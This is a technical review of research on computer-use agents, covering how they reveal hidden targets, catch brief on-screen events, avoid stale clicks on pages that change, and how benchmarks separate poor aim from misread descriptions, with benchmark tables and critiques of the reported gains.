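The paper concludes that the main obstacle is carrying out the revealing action, since naming it adds only 3.1 points. The failed runs complicate this, because Qwen3-VL often never attempted the action. It did not drag in any of the 59 failed runs that required dragging, and it did not scroll in 207 of the 247 that required scrolling. Poor execution of those actions can't explain these failures. The 26-point gain from describing the procedure also suggests that many failures come from not knowing where to apply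 the action and to what, which a planner could put into words.

Even with the dragging procedure spelled out in words, the model solved none of eight draggable-cover tasks in a smaller held-out test set.

Simple scripts did better than the model at some of this work. Scrolling the page in fixed steps brought 68.8% of the off-screen targets into view, while Qwen3-VL revealed and clicked only 15.0% of them. Hovering over common icon positions revealed 61.4% of the targets in the look-alike group, and waiting in one-second steps revealed 87.1% of the delayed ones. Developers could have the agent's software scroll and call the localiser again at each position, provided that the localiser can report that the target isn't there yet. Fixed rules for closing pop-ups and dragging covers succeeded only about 17% of the time, because the right action depends on which object is in the way and how it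 can be moved.

### Training a model to reveal targets

Kim and colleagues trained models on 479 of the tasks and tested them on another 120. Training began with successful runs that people had checked. Only 55 of the 1,141 actions in these runs were drags, so the team repeated each drag four times in the training data, and each pointer movement and wait twice.

The model then practised in a live browser and received rewards based on the results. It gained 2.2 for clicking the target, lost 0.65 for clicking the wrong element, and lost 0.03 for every action. It could also gain small bonuses for progress, such as moving a cover aside. As with GTA1, the model can't learn from rewards for actions it never gets right, so the early practice with drags mattered. Without the rebalancing, reinforcement learning didn't improve the model.

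Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the 120 test tasks from 40.0% to 59.2%, InternVL3.5-8B's from 28.3% to 47.5%, and GUI-Owl's from 35.0% to 52.5%. The test tasks were probably easier than average, since Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.8% on the full set before training. The trained Qwen3-VL solved five of the eight draggable-cover tasks without being told the procedure.

The gain may be somewhat smaller on new software. The team compared saved versions of the model on the same 120 tasks and reported the best, which tends to overstate the result. The test tasks also come from the same 16 applications as the training tasks. The trained model also did better on 16 tasks in the real applications, solving nine while the original solved five, but this is a very small sample.

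### Content that appears between screenshots

An agent that takes one screenshot every three to five seconds may miss a notification that lasts two seconds, and it can't recover the message by scrolling back or opening a menu. A single screenshot also can't show every slide of a carousel.

*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) addresses this with software that monitors the screen between the agent's steps. The software, called the Agent-Computer Observation Interface (AOI), works with existing models without retraining. It samples the screen about three times a second and keeps a frame only if at least 1% of the pixels have changed since the last one it kept, up to five frames per step. If the computer is playing sound, speech-recognition software transcribes it.

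The model then receives the saved frames and the transcript along with the usual screenshot. It responds with its next action and a short note on what is new on the screen. Agents usually drop old images to save space, but these notes stay in the history as text.

In one task, a carousel rotates through five customer reviews, and the agent must count how many contain the word "excellent". At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted which reviews it had seen and whether they contained the word. It gave the correct answer, two, at the third step.

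The task comes from DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks that Li and Shi designed to be impossible to solve reliably from occasional screenshots. It has ten tasks in each of ten groups, including podcasts, meetings, screen recordings, live dashboards, vanishing notifications and games. The table shows how many tasks each of five models completed. In the middle column, the model gets AOI's structured prompt but no extra frames or sound.

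| Model | One screenshot per step | With the structured prompt | With full AOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 57 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 48 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 | 46 | 69 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18 | 34 | 55 |
| Fara-7B | 17 | 21 | 34 |

Between a quarter and just over half of each model's gain came from the prompt, which mainly adds a list of the page's interactive elements, taken from the page's code. That part of the improvement therefore didn't come from seeing more of what happened on the screen. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 processes speech directly and transcribed it almost perfectly, but it completed only 2 of 12 audio tasks because it couldn't find the right fields on the page. With the element list, it completed 11.

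Sound accounts for much of the rest. For Claude, 27 of the 44 additional successes came from the four groups of tasks with speech. Screenshots cannot capture speech, so these tasks provide little evidence about localisers.

The extra frames helped Claude mainly because it wrote notes about them. Adding frames raised its score by about one task without notes and by ten with them. Choosing frames by pixel changes, at fixed intervals or at random made no clear difference. The frames lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 12 tasks. Replacing them with images of random noise lowered it by about as much, so the cause seems to be the number of images rather than their content.

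### A rerun without sound or the element list

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, reran AOI while testing NightWatch, their own screen-monitoring system. They kept the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that don't require audio and removed the element list, so that every method worked from screenshots alone. AOI made no measurable difference in this setting. With MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the agent completed 37.4% of the tasks with AOI and 39.5% without it, a difference of three runs out of 147. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 34.0% with AOI and 34.7% without it.

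The gain disappeared, and leaving out the audio tasks explains only part of this. Of the 49 tasks, 47 come from five visual groups: screen recordings, carousels, dashboards, vanishing notifications and games. In the original experiment, Claude improved from 25 to 37 out of 50 on those groups.

Su and colleagues suggest that AOI captured too few frames on some pages, with 0.19 per step on videos and 0.33 on notifications. However, Claude's original run captured frames at similar rates, 0.31 on screen recordings and 0.18 on notifications, and its score on each group still rose from 4 to 9 out of 10.

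The missing element list is a more likely cause. Without it, an agent that reads the notification in time must still hit the right button from pixels alone. The change of model may also matter, since the extra frames helped Claude, made little difference to GPT-5.4 and harmed Gemini 3 Flash. Raising the step limit from 15 to 50 in the rerun had almost no effect, because only one successful run of the plain agent, and none with AOI, needed more than 15. Running Claude with the frames and notes but without the list would show how much each contributes.

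### DynamicGUIBench

A separate test examines missed events in desktop software. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, built DynamicGUIBench, which has 149 tasks in ten application groups and runs on the OSWorld system. It covers four kinds of content that a screenshot after each action may miss:

- Interruptions, such as a security warning or configuration error that the agent must deal with before continuing
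- Short-lived references, where the task depends on a recent selection or the last setting used
- Changing lists, such as an inbox where the agent must pick the newest message while others arrive
- Content triggers, where something in a text, video or subtitle tells the agent when or how to act

The agent DynamicUI records the screen as video. It groups similar frames, starting with three groups, and a model captions the central frame of each. Another model rates each frame's relevance to the task from 0 to 3 and its confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. If no frame reaches 3, or no confidence score reaches 80, the software doubles the number of groups and tries again. The agent then receives the selected frames.

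Two more steps deal with the agent's own mistakes. One model compares the screenshots before and after each action and corrects the agent's record of what it did, for example when a click misses. GPT-5.4-mini reviews the agent's progress and suggests what to do next.

In one example, a page briefly shows a cache error message with an instruction to click Refresh. DynamicUI detects the message and clicks Refresh. An ordinary agent sees only the login page that follows and repeatedly clicks Login.

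The next table compares DynamicUI with Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it runs on, when each has up to 50 steps. The task counts are again calculated from the percentages.

| Type of content | Tasks | Qwen3-VL-8B | DynamicUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 16 | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Short-lived references | 85 | 12.3% | 20.0% |
| Changing lists | 22 | 13.6% | 22.7% |
| Content triggers | 26 | 19.2% | 15.4% |
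| All | 149 | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The large gain on interruptions amounts to three tasks, and the drop on content triggers amounts to one. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for three of the four categories. Those figures add up to 20.8%, the score of a version without the step that corrects the record, so they probably describe that version.

Choosing informative frames raised the overall score from 15.1% to 17.4%, about three tasks. Most of the remaining gain came from having GPT-5.4-mini review the agent's progress. When Qwen3-VL-8B reviewed its own progress, the score fell to 11.3%, below the plain agent's. With one or three evenly spaced frames instead of selected ones, the agent scored 16.8% and 16.4% respectively. AOI's results on Claude also suggest that extra frames do little by themselves.

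DynamicUI still failed 116 of the 149 tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B completes 25.8% of ordinary OSWorld tasks, so many of these failures would probably remain even if the agent saw everything that happened on the screen.

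## Pages that change before the click lands

A localiser can choose the right element, aim at its exact centre and still miss, because several seconds pass between the screenshot and the click. If the page moves the target in that time, the click is a stale action and lands where the target used to be.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, isolated this effect by having Qwen3.8-27B click a balloon on a frozen screen and on a moving one. When the balloon stayed still until the model answered, the model hit it in all 100 trials. When the balloon kept drifting at 8 pixels per second, the model missed in all 100, although it correctly located the balloon in its screenshot and every click arrived before the deadline.

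Ordinary websites also change between the screenshot and the click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Forbes homepage, which displays its articles and then loads an advertisement over part of them. An agent that chose an article from the early screenshot may click the advertisement instead and end up on another site. A person would notice the advertisement and avoid it, but the agent gets no new image before it clicks.

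### How old the screenshot is

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between capturing a screenshot and sending the resulting click on ten OSWorld tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks with one model give only a rough average, but other measurements are similar or longer. Xu cites a range of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds for agents on Android phones, and GPT-5.5 took even longer per action on Kim and colleagues' carousel tasks.

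If a target drifts steadily, a longer delay between the screenshot and the click means a larger error. If the page shifts only once, a longer delay doesn't make the shift larger, but does make it more likely to happen during the delay. For example, if a page inserts a banner once a minute at a random moment, an agent with a delay of 6.5 seconds has about an 11% chance of taking its screenshot before the banner appears and clicking afterwards. With a delay of one second, the chance would be under 2%.

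Test environments probably make such shifts look rarer than they are, because most give the agent a prepared computer that nobody else is using. In a list of requirements for agents on everyday computers, *OpenGCUA* (2026) points out that a real user may keep working while the agent runs, and that unrelated applications change the screen while the agent reasons.

### Four events in one step

The length of the delay doesn't reveal what went wrong during it. Chen and Wang therefore divide each step into four events:

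1. Change: something relevant to the task changes on the screen.
2. Observation: a screenshot becomes available to the agent's software.
3. Commitment: the software fixes the action and can no longer revise it.
4. Receipt: the application receives the click or keystroke.

Four kinds of failure differ in the order of these events. The table shows each one on a form whose Continue button moves down when a banner appears above it.

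| Failure | What happens on the form | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The banner appears before commitment, but no screenshot has captured it yet | Capturing the screen more often |
| Stale | A newer screenshot shows the banner, but the agent still uses the old one | Letting the newer screenshot change the pending click |
| Invalidated | The click is right at commitment, and the banner appears before the application receives it | Delivering the click faster |
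| Late | The form expires before the click arrives | Answering faster |

Chen and Wang use "stale" for only one of the four failures, but the missed and invalidated clicks are also stale in the wider sense, because each was correct for the screenshot it was based on.

In two of their runs, an agent had to click a notification, and 400 milliseconds passed between the observation and the receipt of the click. Both clicks failed. In one run, the notification vanished after commitment, while the click was on its way. In the other, it vanished before commitment, but the latest screenshot still showed it. Faster delivery might have made the first click succeed, while a fresher screenshot would have shown the agent in the second run that the notification was gone. The two runs would look identical in a log that recorded only the 400-millisecond delay.

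### The arithmetic of a moving target

The balloon task gives a simple rule for when a click misses. If the localiser aims for the centre of the target and the target moves sideways at a steady speed, then:

drift = speed × delay

the click misses when drift > half the target's width

Qwen3.8-27B took about 5.3 seconds to respond in the notification task. In one of Chen and Wang's balloon examples, the click landed 84 pixels from the balloon, which is how far the balloon would travel in about 5.3 seconds at 16 pixels per second, the fastest speed they tested. With that delay, a balloon moving at 2 pixels per second drifts about 11 pixels, and the original click hit it in all 100 trials. At 4 pixels per second, the balloon drifts about 21 pixels, and the click missed in all 100. The balloon's half-width must therefore be between about 11 and 21 pixels, which makes the balloon roughly the size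 of an ordinary toolbar button.

The same rule applies to a Save button 38 pixels wide. Its edge is 19 pixels from its centre, so with Xu's average delay of 6.51 seconds, a click aimed at its centre would miss if the button moved faster than about 2.9 pixels per second. Few buttons drift like this, but items in scrolling tickers do, usually much faster. A banner that pushes the button down by 48 pixels between the screenshot and the click causes a miss however long the delay is.

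Better aim helps very little here. A localiser that lands 5 pixels off the centre of the Save button has a margin of 14 pixels, compared with 19 for a perfect one. At a drift of 4 pixels per second, the extra 5 pixels give the agent just over a second more to click.

### Frozen, replayed and live pages

An agent may fail on a changing page because the changes lead it to choose the wrong action, or because the right action is out of date by the time it arrives. To tell these apart, Chen and Wang built ChronotopeGym, a set of five tasks that run under three conditions. In Paused, the page stays frozen while the agent decides. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots as it would on a live page, but the test accepts an action that was right for the first screenshot. In Live, the action must be right when the application receives it.

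The five tasks are clicking a notification before it disappears, clicking a moving balloon, typing an authenticator code that may expire, clicking a button that a banner moves, and buying or selling according to a trading signal that may reverse. The table gives Qwen3.8-27B's success on three of them.

| Task | Frozen | Replay | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification that disappears after 4 seconds | 100% | 100% | 0% |
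| Balloon moving at 8 pixels per second | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Trading signal that reverses after 2 seconds | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The changing images did not confuse the model, which got perfect scores on them in Replay. Another agent, which used separate models for planning and localising, fell from 96% in Replay to 29% in Live.

The three zeros have different causes. The notification click was late because the response took 5.3 seconds and the deadline was 4 seconds. The other two actions arrived in time but no longer fitted the page. A faster model would fix the first problem but might not fix the others. The signal reverses after 2 seconds, so even a 3-second response would be wrong.

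In a further experiment with the balloon, Chen and Wang separated the effect of the screenshot's age from that of response speed. They kept the timing of the model call, the commitment and the click's arrival the same, and changed only which screenshot supplied the coordinates. At 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, clicks always missed when aimed at the balloon's position in the first screenshot and always hit when aimed at its position in the latest screenshot before commitment.

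The tasks are much simpler than ordinary computer use, with one clear target and a change that the researchers scheduled. They show that movement alone can turn perfect localisation into complete failure, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Keep the click, restart the model or update the coordinates

When the page changes while the model is still working, the agent's software can keep the click that the model chooses, restart the model on a new screenshot, or keep the decision and replace only the coordinates. Chen and Wang ran 100 trials of each. The table gives the number of successes with Qwen3.8-27B.

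| Change during the response | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once, after 2 seconds | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Authenticator code changes once, after 2 seconds | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner displaces a button after 2 seconds | 0 | Not reported | 100 |
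| Named balloon moves among others at 8 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 99 |

When the balloon drifted at 2 pixels per second, restarting the model turned 100 successes into 100 failures. The software restarted the model once the balloon had moved 6 pixels, which took about 3 seconds, and the balloon kept drifting while the model worked on its second answer. Without a restart, the click only just hit. A restart added up to 6.1 seconds, so the second answer was presumably a little too slow or based on a screenshot that was already a few seconds old. At 1 pixel per second, the balloon moved only about 5 pixels during the whole response, which is below the 6-pixel limit, so the model probably never restarted.

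The failure at 4 pixels per second doesn't depend on such a narrow margin. If a target moves more than half its width during one model call, every new call produces a click that is already out of date, so restarting doesn't help.

Restarting works after a single jump because the second call starts from a screenshot that shows the balloon in its final position, and nothing moves while the model answers. It also works for a code that changes once and then stays valid. The two calls together take about twice as long as one, so an action with a short deadline could still arrive too late.

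Updating avoids the second call because the model's decision to click the balloon is still correct. The software looks up the balloon's position in the newest screenshot and puts those coordinates into the pending click. In Chronotope, the control software that Chen and Wang built, this takes a median of 1.2 milliseconds. In that time, a balloon moving at 16 pixels per second travels about a fiftieth of a pixel. With a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, updating raised success at 8 pixels per second from 0 to 69 out of 100.

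This speed depends on knowing in advance what to look for. Chen and Wang wrote a separate update routine for each task, and a routine that tracks a balloon can't find "the Continue button below the address form" on an unfamiliar page. A general version would need a localiser that finds any described element again within a fraction of a second. The experiment shows how much an up-to-date position helps, but not how an agent could get one on any page.

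Updating a click's coordinates doesn't help when the decision behind it is out of date. Suppose a trading signal changes from buy to sell after the model looks at the screen but before its order arrives. Even if the software finds the Buy button's latest position, the agent will place the wrong order. The model has to decide again, which works only if the signal doesn't change again before the new order arrives.

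Jiang and colleagues include a shopping version of the same problem, in which the agent is allowed to buy a ticket only if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent checks and $700 when it clicks. The Buy button hasn't moved, so a localisation test would count the click as a hit, even though the price is now above the user's limit.

### Comparing the screen just before the click

A simpler precaution is to take another screenshot immediately before the click and compare it with the one the model used. Xu's version makes three comparisons, and any one of them can stop the click:

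1. It cuts a square of 160 × 160 pixels around the click point from both screenshots and computes their structural similarity, a score of 1 for identical images. The click stops if the score is below 0.92.
2. It compares the rest of the screen and stops the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed by more than 20 grey levels out of 255.
3. It compares the lists of open windows and stops the click if a new window has a word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title.

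The check needs no AI model and adds less than a tenth of a second in Xu's set-up. A second model call would add about 5 seconds, nearly as long as the delay it is meant to guard against. Xu ran the check 30 times on a calm desktop and it never wrongly stopped a click, but with so few trials the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

The pixel comparison is less reliable on busier screens. On a 1,920 × 1,080 display, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, roughly a 64 × 64 square. A dashboard that redraws one small chart can exceed that limit while every button stays in place. Because the comparison measures only how many pixels changed, not what they depict, a new chart value and a dialog over the target can produce the same result.

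False alarms can also repeat. If a dashboard refreshes every 5 seconds and the model takes 6.5 seconds to choose a click, the dashboard will refresh during every response. The software then rejects each click and the model starts again, possibly until time runs out.

Su and colleagues found this weakness when they compared Xu's check with NightWatch on DynaCU-Bench, the set of browser tasks with changing content. With MiMo-V2.6-Flash as the agent's model, the check lowered the success rate on live dashboards from 70.4% to 51.9%, and on brief notifications from 36.7% to 20.0%. These groups have only nine and ten tasks, each run three times, but the drops are consistent with the explanation. The overhead was also higher than Xu measured, with the extra screenshot and window list taking 1.4 seconds per checked click on OSWorld.

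Web pages allow a more exact comparison. Jiang and colleagues use two standard browser functions to record changes to the page's elements, text and element sizes while the model is deciding. If the record is empty, the click goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels it and alerts the user. The record leaves out cosmetic changes such as a new background colour, but a stock price that updates every second would still make the software cancel every click.

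Both checks leave a short gap between the final comparison and the arrival of the click. Jiang and colleagues report a gap of around a hundred milliseconds for theirs, and an advertisement that appears during it can still intercept the click. Chen and Wang classify this case as invalidated, and no comparison made before the agent commits to the click can detect it.

A check can only block a bad click. On the drifting balloon, it would reject one click after another, and the agent would fail the task without ever clicking the wrong place. That is better than clicking a Delete button by mistake. The checks also help with security, because an attacker can deliberately change the screen during the delay to misdirect the agent.

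### NightWatch, a small model that watches the screen

NightWatch replaces the fixed pixel rule with a model that estimates whether a change matters. This watcher has only 0.8 billion parameters and runs beside the agent, which keeps its own model and instructions. When enough pixels change in a stream of ten frames per second, the software sends the watcher the old and new images with fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the target is still in the same place. The watcher returns a probability for each answer, and simple thresholds determine what happens next.

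The software can intervene in three ways:

- It interrupts the model while it is still reasoning if a new dialog, error or page appears, and restarts the step from the current screen. The probability has to reach 0.5.
- It voids a finished click if the target has gone, changed or disappeared under something else. This needs a probability of 0.8.
- It wakes the agent after an action as soon as the page has settled, instead of waiting for a fixed time. This needs a probability of 0.99 that the page has settled, and the watcher must not report that it is still loading.

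In a colour-matching game, the agent chose a cyan swatch, but the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. The watcher gave a probability of 0.97 that the target was no longer there. The software discarded the click, which would have hit an orange swatch, and the agent's next click was correct.

The wake deals with screenshots taken too early. Agents usually pause after each action so that the page can finish changing, and the official OSWorld scripts use pauses from 0 to 10 seconds. Su and colleagues found that pages took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle, but the slowest 1% took more than 15.8 seconds, so no fixed pause suits every action. If the pause is too short, the model receives a screenshot of a half-loaded page whose buttons may still move.

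The table compares three versions of the agent, all using MiMo-V2.6-Flash. The first waits for a fixed time after each action, the second adds Xu's check, and the third uses NightWatch.

| Measure | Fixed waits | Pre-click check | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld: tasks completed | 66.3% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| OSWorld: steps with a stale action | 17.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld: steps based on a screenshot taken too early | 9.6% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
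| OSWorld: time per task outside model calls | 197 s | 219 s | 133 s |
| DynaCU-Bench: tasks completed | 39.5% | 33.3% | 44.2% |
| DynaCU-Bench: live dashboards | 70.4% | 51.9% | 81.5% |

On OSWorld, NightWatch halved the share of stale actions, but the success rate stayed about the same. It rose by 1.7 points, or five runs out of 300, which is well within chance. This is partly because the measure counts an action as stale if any part of the screen changed noticeably between the screenshot and the action. A new line in a terminal or a loading picture counts even when the target button hasn't moved.

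Su and colleagues also counted the actions for which at least 5% of the area around the target had changed, a stricter measure that gives a better idea of how many clicks were at risk. These made up 1.2% of targeted actions with fixed waits and 0.8% with NightWatch, so a changing page can explain only a small share of missed clicks on a quiet desktop. Most of NightWatch's benefit on OSWorld was speed, which came mainly from waking the agent sooner. It voided only 0.03 actions per task.

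Voiding clicks matters more on DynaCU-Bench, where the page often changes by itself. When NightWatch ran without voiding, 15.9% of targeted actions went to an area that had changed, compared with 3.6% for the full system. This is the clearest evidence that NightWatch reduces clicks on outdated targets.

The evidence that NightWatch also helps the agent complete more tasks is weaker. The rise from 39.5% to 44.2% is about seven more successful runs out of 147. In a separate set of runs, a version of the fixed-wait agent built into NightWatch's control software scored 33.3%, so two measurements of nearly the same baseline differ by more than the gain. With the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, the agent scored 34.7% both with and without NightWatch. The stronger result on dashboards fits the design, since the watcher can ignore a refresh that doesn't change the target, but it comes from only nine tasks.

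The watcher has to be fast as well as accurate. When Su and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter model with the same questions, each call took 7.6 seconds and the agent completed 32.7% of tasks. A watcher this slow gives results for a screen that is already out of date. The small model takes about a quarter of a second for its check before a click.

### Pages that change faster than the model can answer

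Interrupting and voiding let the model start again, but they don't make its next answer faster, so that answer is also out of date if the page changes again before the model finishes. On 21 of the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks, the agent failed every run, both with fixed waits and with NightWatch. It ran out of time in 53 of the 63 NightWatch runs on those tasks. It spent 9.1 seconds generating text for each action, and the notification or game position it needed often changed sooner than that.

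A faster agent can meet shorter deadlines. Chen and Wang compared Chronotope with Agent S3, an existing agent that reviews its progress, plans in words and calls a separate localiser. With the same 27-billion-parameter model, Chronotope cut total response time by 85.5%. When a notification stayed on screen for 8 seconds, Chronotope clicked in time in every trial and Agent S3 in none. Most of the time saved came from writing less text. Agent S3 spent about 74% of its time writing checks, analysis, plans and descriptions of actions, and 16.2% on two calls to its localiser.

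Skipping the reasoning step saves time, but on harder screens some localisers aim better when they reason first. A smaller model that answers at once may choose the wrong element, and a larger model may take too long to choose the right one. Chronotope kept a 0.8-billion-parameter model at 96% success with a 2-second deadline on the notification task, which has one obvious button. Neither system succeeded with a 1-second deadline.

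Another approach is to prepare the answer before the page changes. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, tested this with a prompt that appeared briefly and asked for one of three keys. Before the prompt appeared, the model wrote a short set of rules, such as pressing Enter if the prompt asks for Enter. When it appeared, a much shorter model call picked the matching rule and the software pressed the key. With a 650-millisecond window, successes rose from 21 to 33 out of 42 trials.

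The rules take time to prepare, so in these tests the screen had to stay quiet for about 2.4 seconds before the prompt appeared. If the prompt came during preparation, the agent missed it. Badly written rules also caused errors. In a version with five possible keys, some planners wrote a general rule such as "Prompt visible", which matched any prompt, so the agent pressed the wrong key.

Prepared answers don't solve the localiser's problem, because a rule can't include the position of a button that hasn't appeared yet. Dong and colleagues also ran their method on 39 DynaCU-Bench tasks, where it completed 6 and an ordinary agent completed 7. The four tasks that only the prepared agent completed were all dashboards where the possible responses were known in advance. The five that only the ordinary agent completed required several steps or depended on a value or position that became visible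 late.

Software could predict where a steadily moving balloon will be by adding its speed times the expected delay to its position, but the delay varies too much for this to work well from an old screenshot. In Xu's measurements, the delay had a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds. At 8 pixels per second, that gives a typical error of about 29 pixels, more than half the width of the Save button. Prediction is more promising over the few milliseconds between commitment and receipt, and Chen and Wang suggest it for future work.

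Existing agents are fast enough for many of the time limits in everyday software. In a survey of 19 documented response times, Dong and colleagues found that authenticator codes and login approvals usually allow 10 seconds or more. Pop-up messages last between 1 and 10 seconds, which overlaps the delays Xu measured, and hotkeys at computer start-up can allow less than a second. A long deadline doesn't help when the target keeps moving, because the agent needs the target's position at the moment of the click. A localiser that can find any described element that quickly does not yet exist.

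## Tests that separate bad aim from misread descriptions

When a click misses on a page that has not changed, the localiser has either chosen the wrong element or chosen the right one and placed the click outside it. Researchers disagree about which happens more often. This matters to developers because an enlarged crop can correct poor aim, while a misread description needs better wording or different training.

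The two explanations predict different results in a test:

| What the researcher does | If the localiser aims badly | If it misreads the description |
|---|---|---|
| Checks where the misses land | Close to the target | On other elements, including any landmark that the description names |
| Describes the same target differently | Accuracy barely changes | Accuracy changes a lot |
| Enlarges the target | Accuracy rises | Accuracy barely changes |
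| Changes "left of Save" to "right of Save" | The click moves to the other side of Save | The click may stay where it was |
| Asks for the number of a marked element instead of a point | Most misses disappear | Many misses remain |

### Pairs that reverse one relation

Jahin and Parvez's GUI-Primitives test has 994 items in 497 pairs. Both items in a pair use the same screenshot and landmark, but the relation changes from "left of" to "right of", so the correct answer moves from one candidate element to the other. A localiser that clicks the same place both times can get at most one of the two items right.

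The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, hit 31.3% of the targets, and 32.4% on a subset of 185 items that people had checked. Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 22.0%. Jahin and Parvez then sorted all 18,886 answers by where the point fell. The last column of the table below covers only the answers that landed on one of the two candidates.

| Relation | On the target | On the other candidate | Outside both | Correct choice between candidates |
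|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 90% |
| Above or below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 90% |
| Nearest or farthest | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 89% |
| Position in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 82% |
| Same row or same column | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% | 73% |
| Inside or outside | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% | 55% |
| Fully visible or partly covered | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% | 55% |

For the first four relations, the models usually chose the correct candidate when they clicked on one. The two rates of 55% are statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The row-and-column figure is unreliable because it falls from 73% to 53% under a looser rule for assigning clicks to candidates.

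Jahin and Parvez conclude that the models mostly understand the relations but fail to find the elements. Consistent with this, when they prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to work through the relation in writing before clicking, it named the relation correctly but still gave the wrong coordinates, and its accuracy rose by only 0.5 points.

### Clicks outside both candidates

A click outside both candidates may be well aimed at the wrong element. In one item, Opus was told to click the element above "replace" and clicked the landmark, the replace button itself. Clicks on or close to the landmark made up 28% of Opus's failures on these items and 21% of GPT-5's. Better aim wouldn't fix a click on the landmark. The error looks like the word matching that makes localisers click a label instead of its field.

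Models also often gave nearly the same point for both instructions in a pair, as if the relation made no difference. This happened in 37% of the failed pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 25% for Opus and 24% for GPT-5. These cases can overlap with the clicks on landmarks, so these percentages can't be added to the ones for landmark clicks.

The high rates of correct choice cover only answers that landed on one of the two candidates, so they leave out all the failures in which the model clicked the landmark. For "nearest or farthest", only 184 of about 2,700 answers landed on a candidate.

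A second measure seems to support poor aim, but it is too generous to show much. It counts a click as close if it falls within two target diagonals of the target's centre. On the software-drawn screenshots, the seven models in this comparison scored between 62% and 76% on this measure, although none hit more than 36.3% of the targets. Jahin and Parvez take this as a sign of slight imprecision. For a square target, however, the circle is very large:

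area of circle / area of target = π × (2 × diagonal)² / side² = 8π ≈ 25

The median target on these screenshots covers 1.3% of the image, so the circle would cover up to a third of it. Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision chose the top-left corner of the screen on 46% of all items. It hit 1.7% of the software-drawn targets, but 61.6% of its answers counted as close.

On real screenshots, where targets are much smaller, only 3% to 23% of clicks counted as close. Jahin and Parvez conclude that the models chose the wrong element on these screenshots.

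### Marking the two candidates

In another experiment, Jahin and Parvez numbered only the two candidates in each pair, so the model had to pick one of two numbers.

| Model | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 57% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 10% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% |

Guessing between two marks gives 50%. If a model knows the answer for a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, then:

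accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2

k = 2 × accuracy − 1

GPT-5's 87% implies that it chose correctly without guessing about 74% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-5 can interpret most of the relations and that its errors come from failing to find the elements or point at them. By the same estimate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly without guessing only about 14% of the time and OS-Atlas about 4%, although the marks showed exactly where to look.

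Those two models may be unable to apply the relations, or they may be bad at using marks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 81% on list positions without marks and 32.4 points lower with them, so the marks caused at least some of the difficulty. Opus scored 40%, worse than a coin toss, so it often chose the wrong mark or gave an answer that matched neither. Jahin and Parvez suggest that Opus gained little because it already does for itself what the marks do for other models, but that is hard to reconcile with such a low score.

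The experiment is useful only as a diagnostic, because the marks come from the answer key. An agent wouldn't know which two elements to mark, so it would have to mark them all, and the localiser would have to choose among dozens of marks or more. With the marks, the model also no longer has to search the page, ignore other elements or produce coordinates, so GPT-5's gain of 57 points doesn't show how much of its error came from poor aim.

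### Weak points in the test

Software drew the screenshots for 704 of the 994 items, using a fixed layout of toolbar, sidebar and tiles, sometimes with a dialog. These include every item that tests inside versus outside or covered versus visible, so the near-chance results may not hold for real programs. The inside-versus-outside items also use only four landmarks.

The fixed layout may help models that make little use of the screenshot. When Jahin and Parvez gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a screenshot from a different item of the same type, its accuracy fell only from 22.0% to 14.8%, presumably because targets often sit in similar places. With a blank image it still scored 6.5%.

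The human score of 96.9% comes from a much easier task than the models faced. Five people chose between two candidate boxes and the majority answer was scored, while the models had to find one point on the whole screen. Jahin and Parvez therefore also compared the human score with the models' accuracy when they landed on a candidate. On the 185 checked items, Opus landed on a candidate 62 times and chose the correct one 60 times (96.8%). This comparison favours Opus, because people answered every item while Opus is scored only on the third where it had already found a candidate. Nobody has measured how often people hit the target when they can click anywhere.

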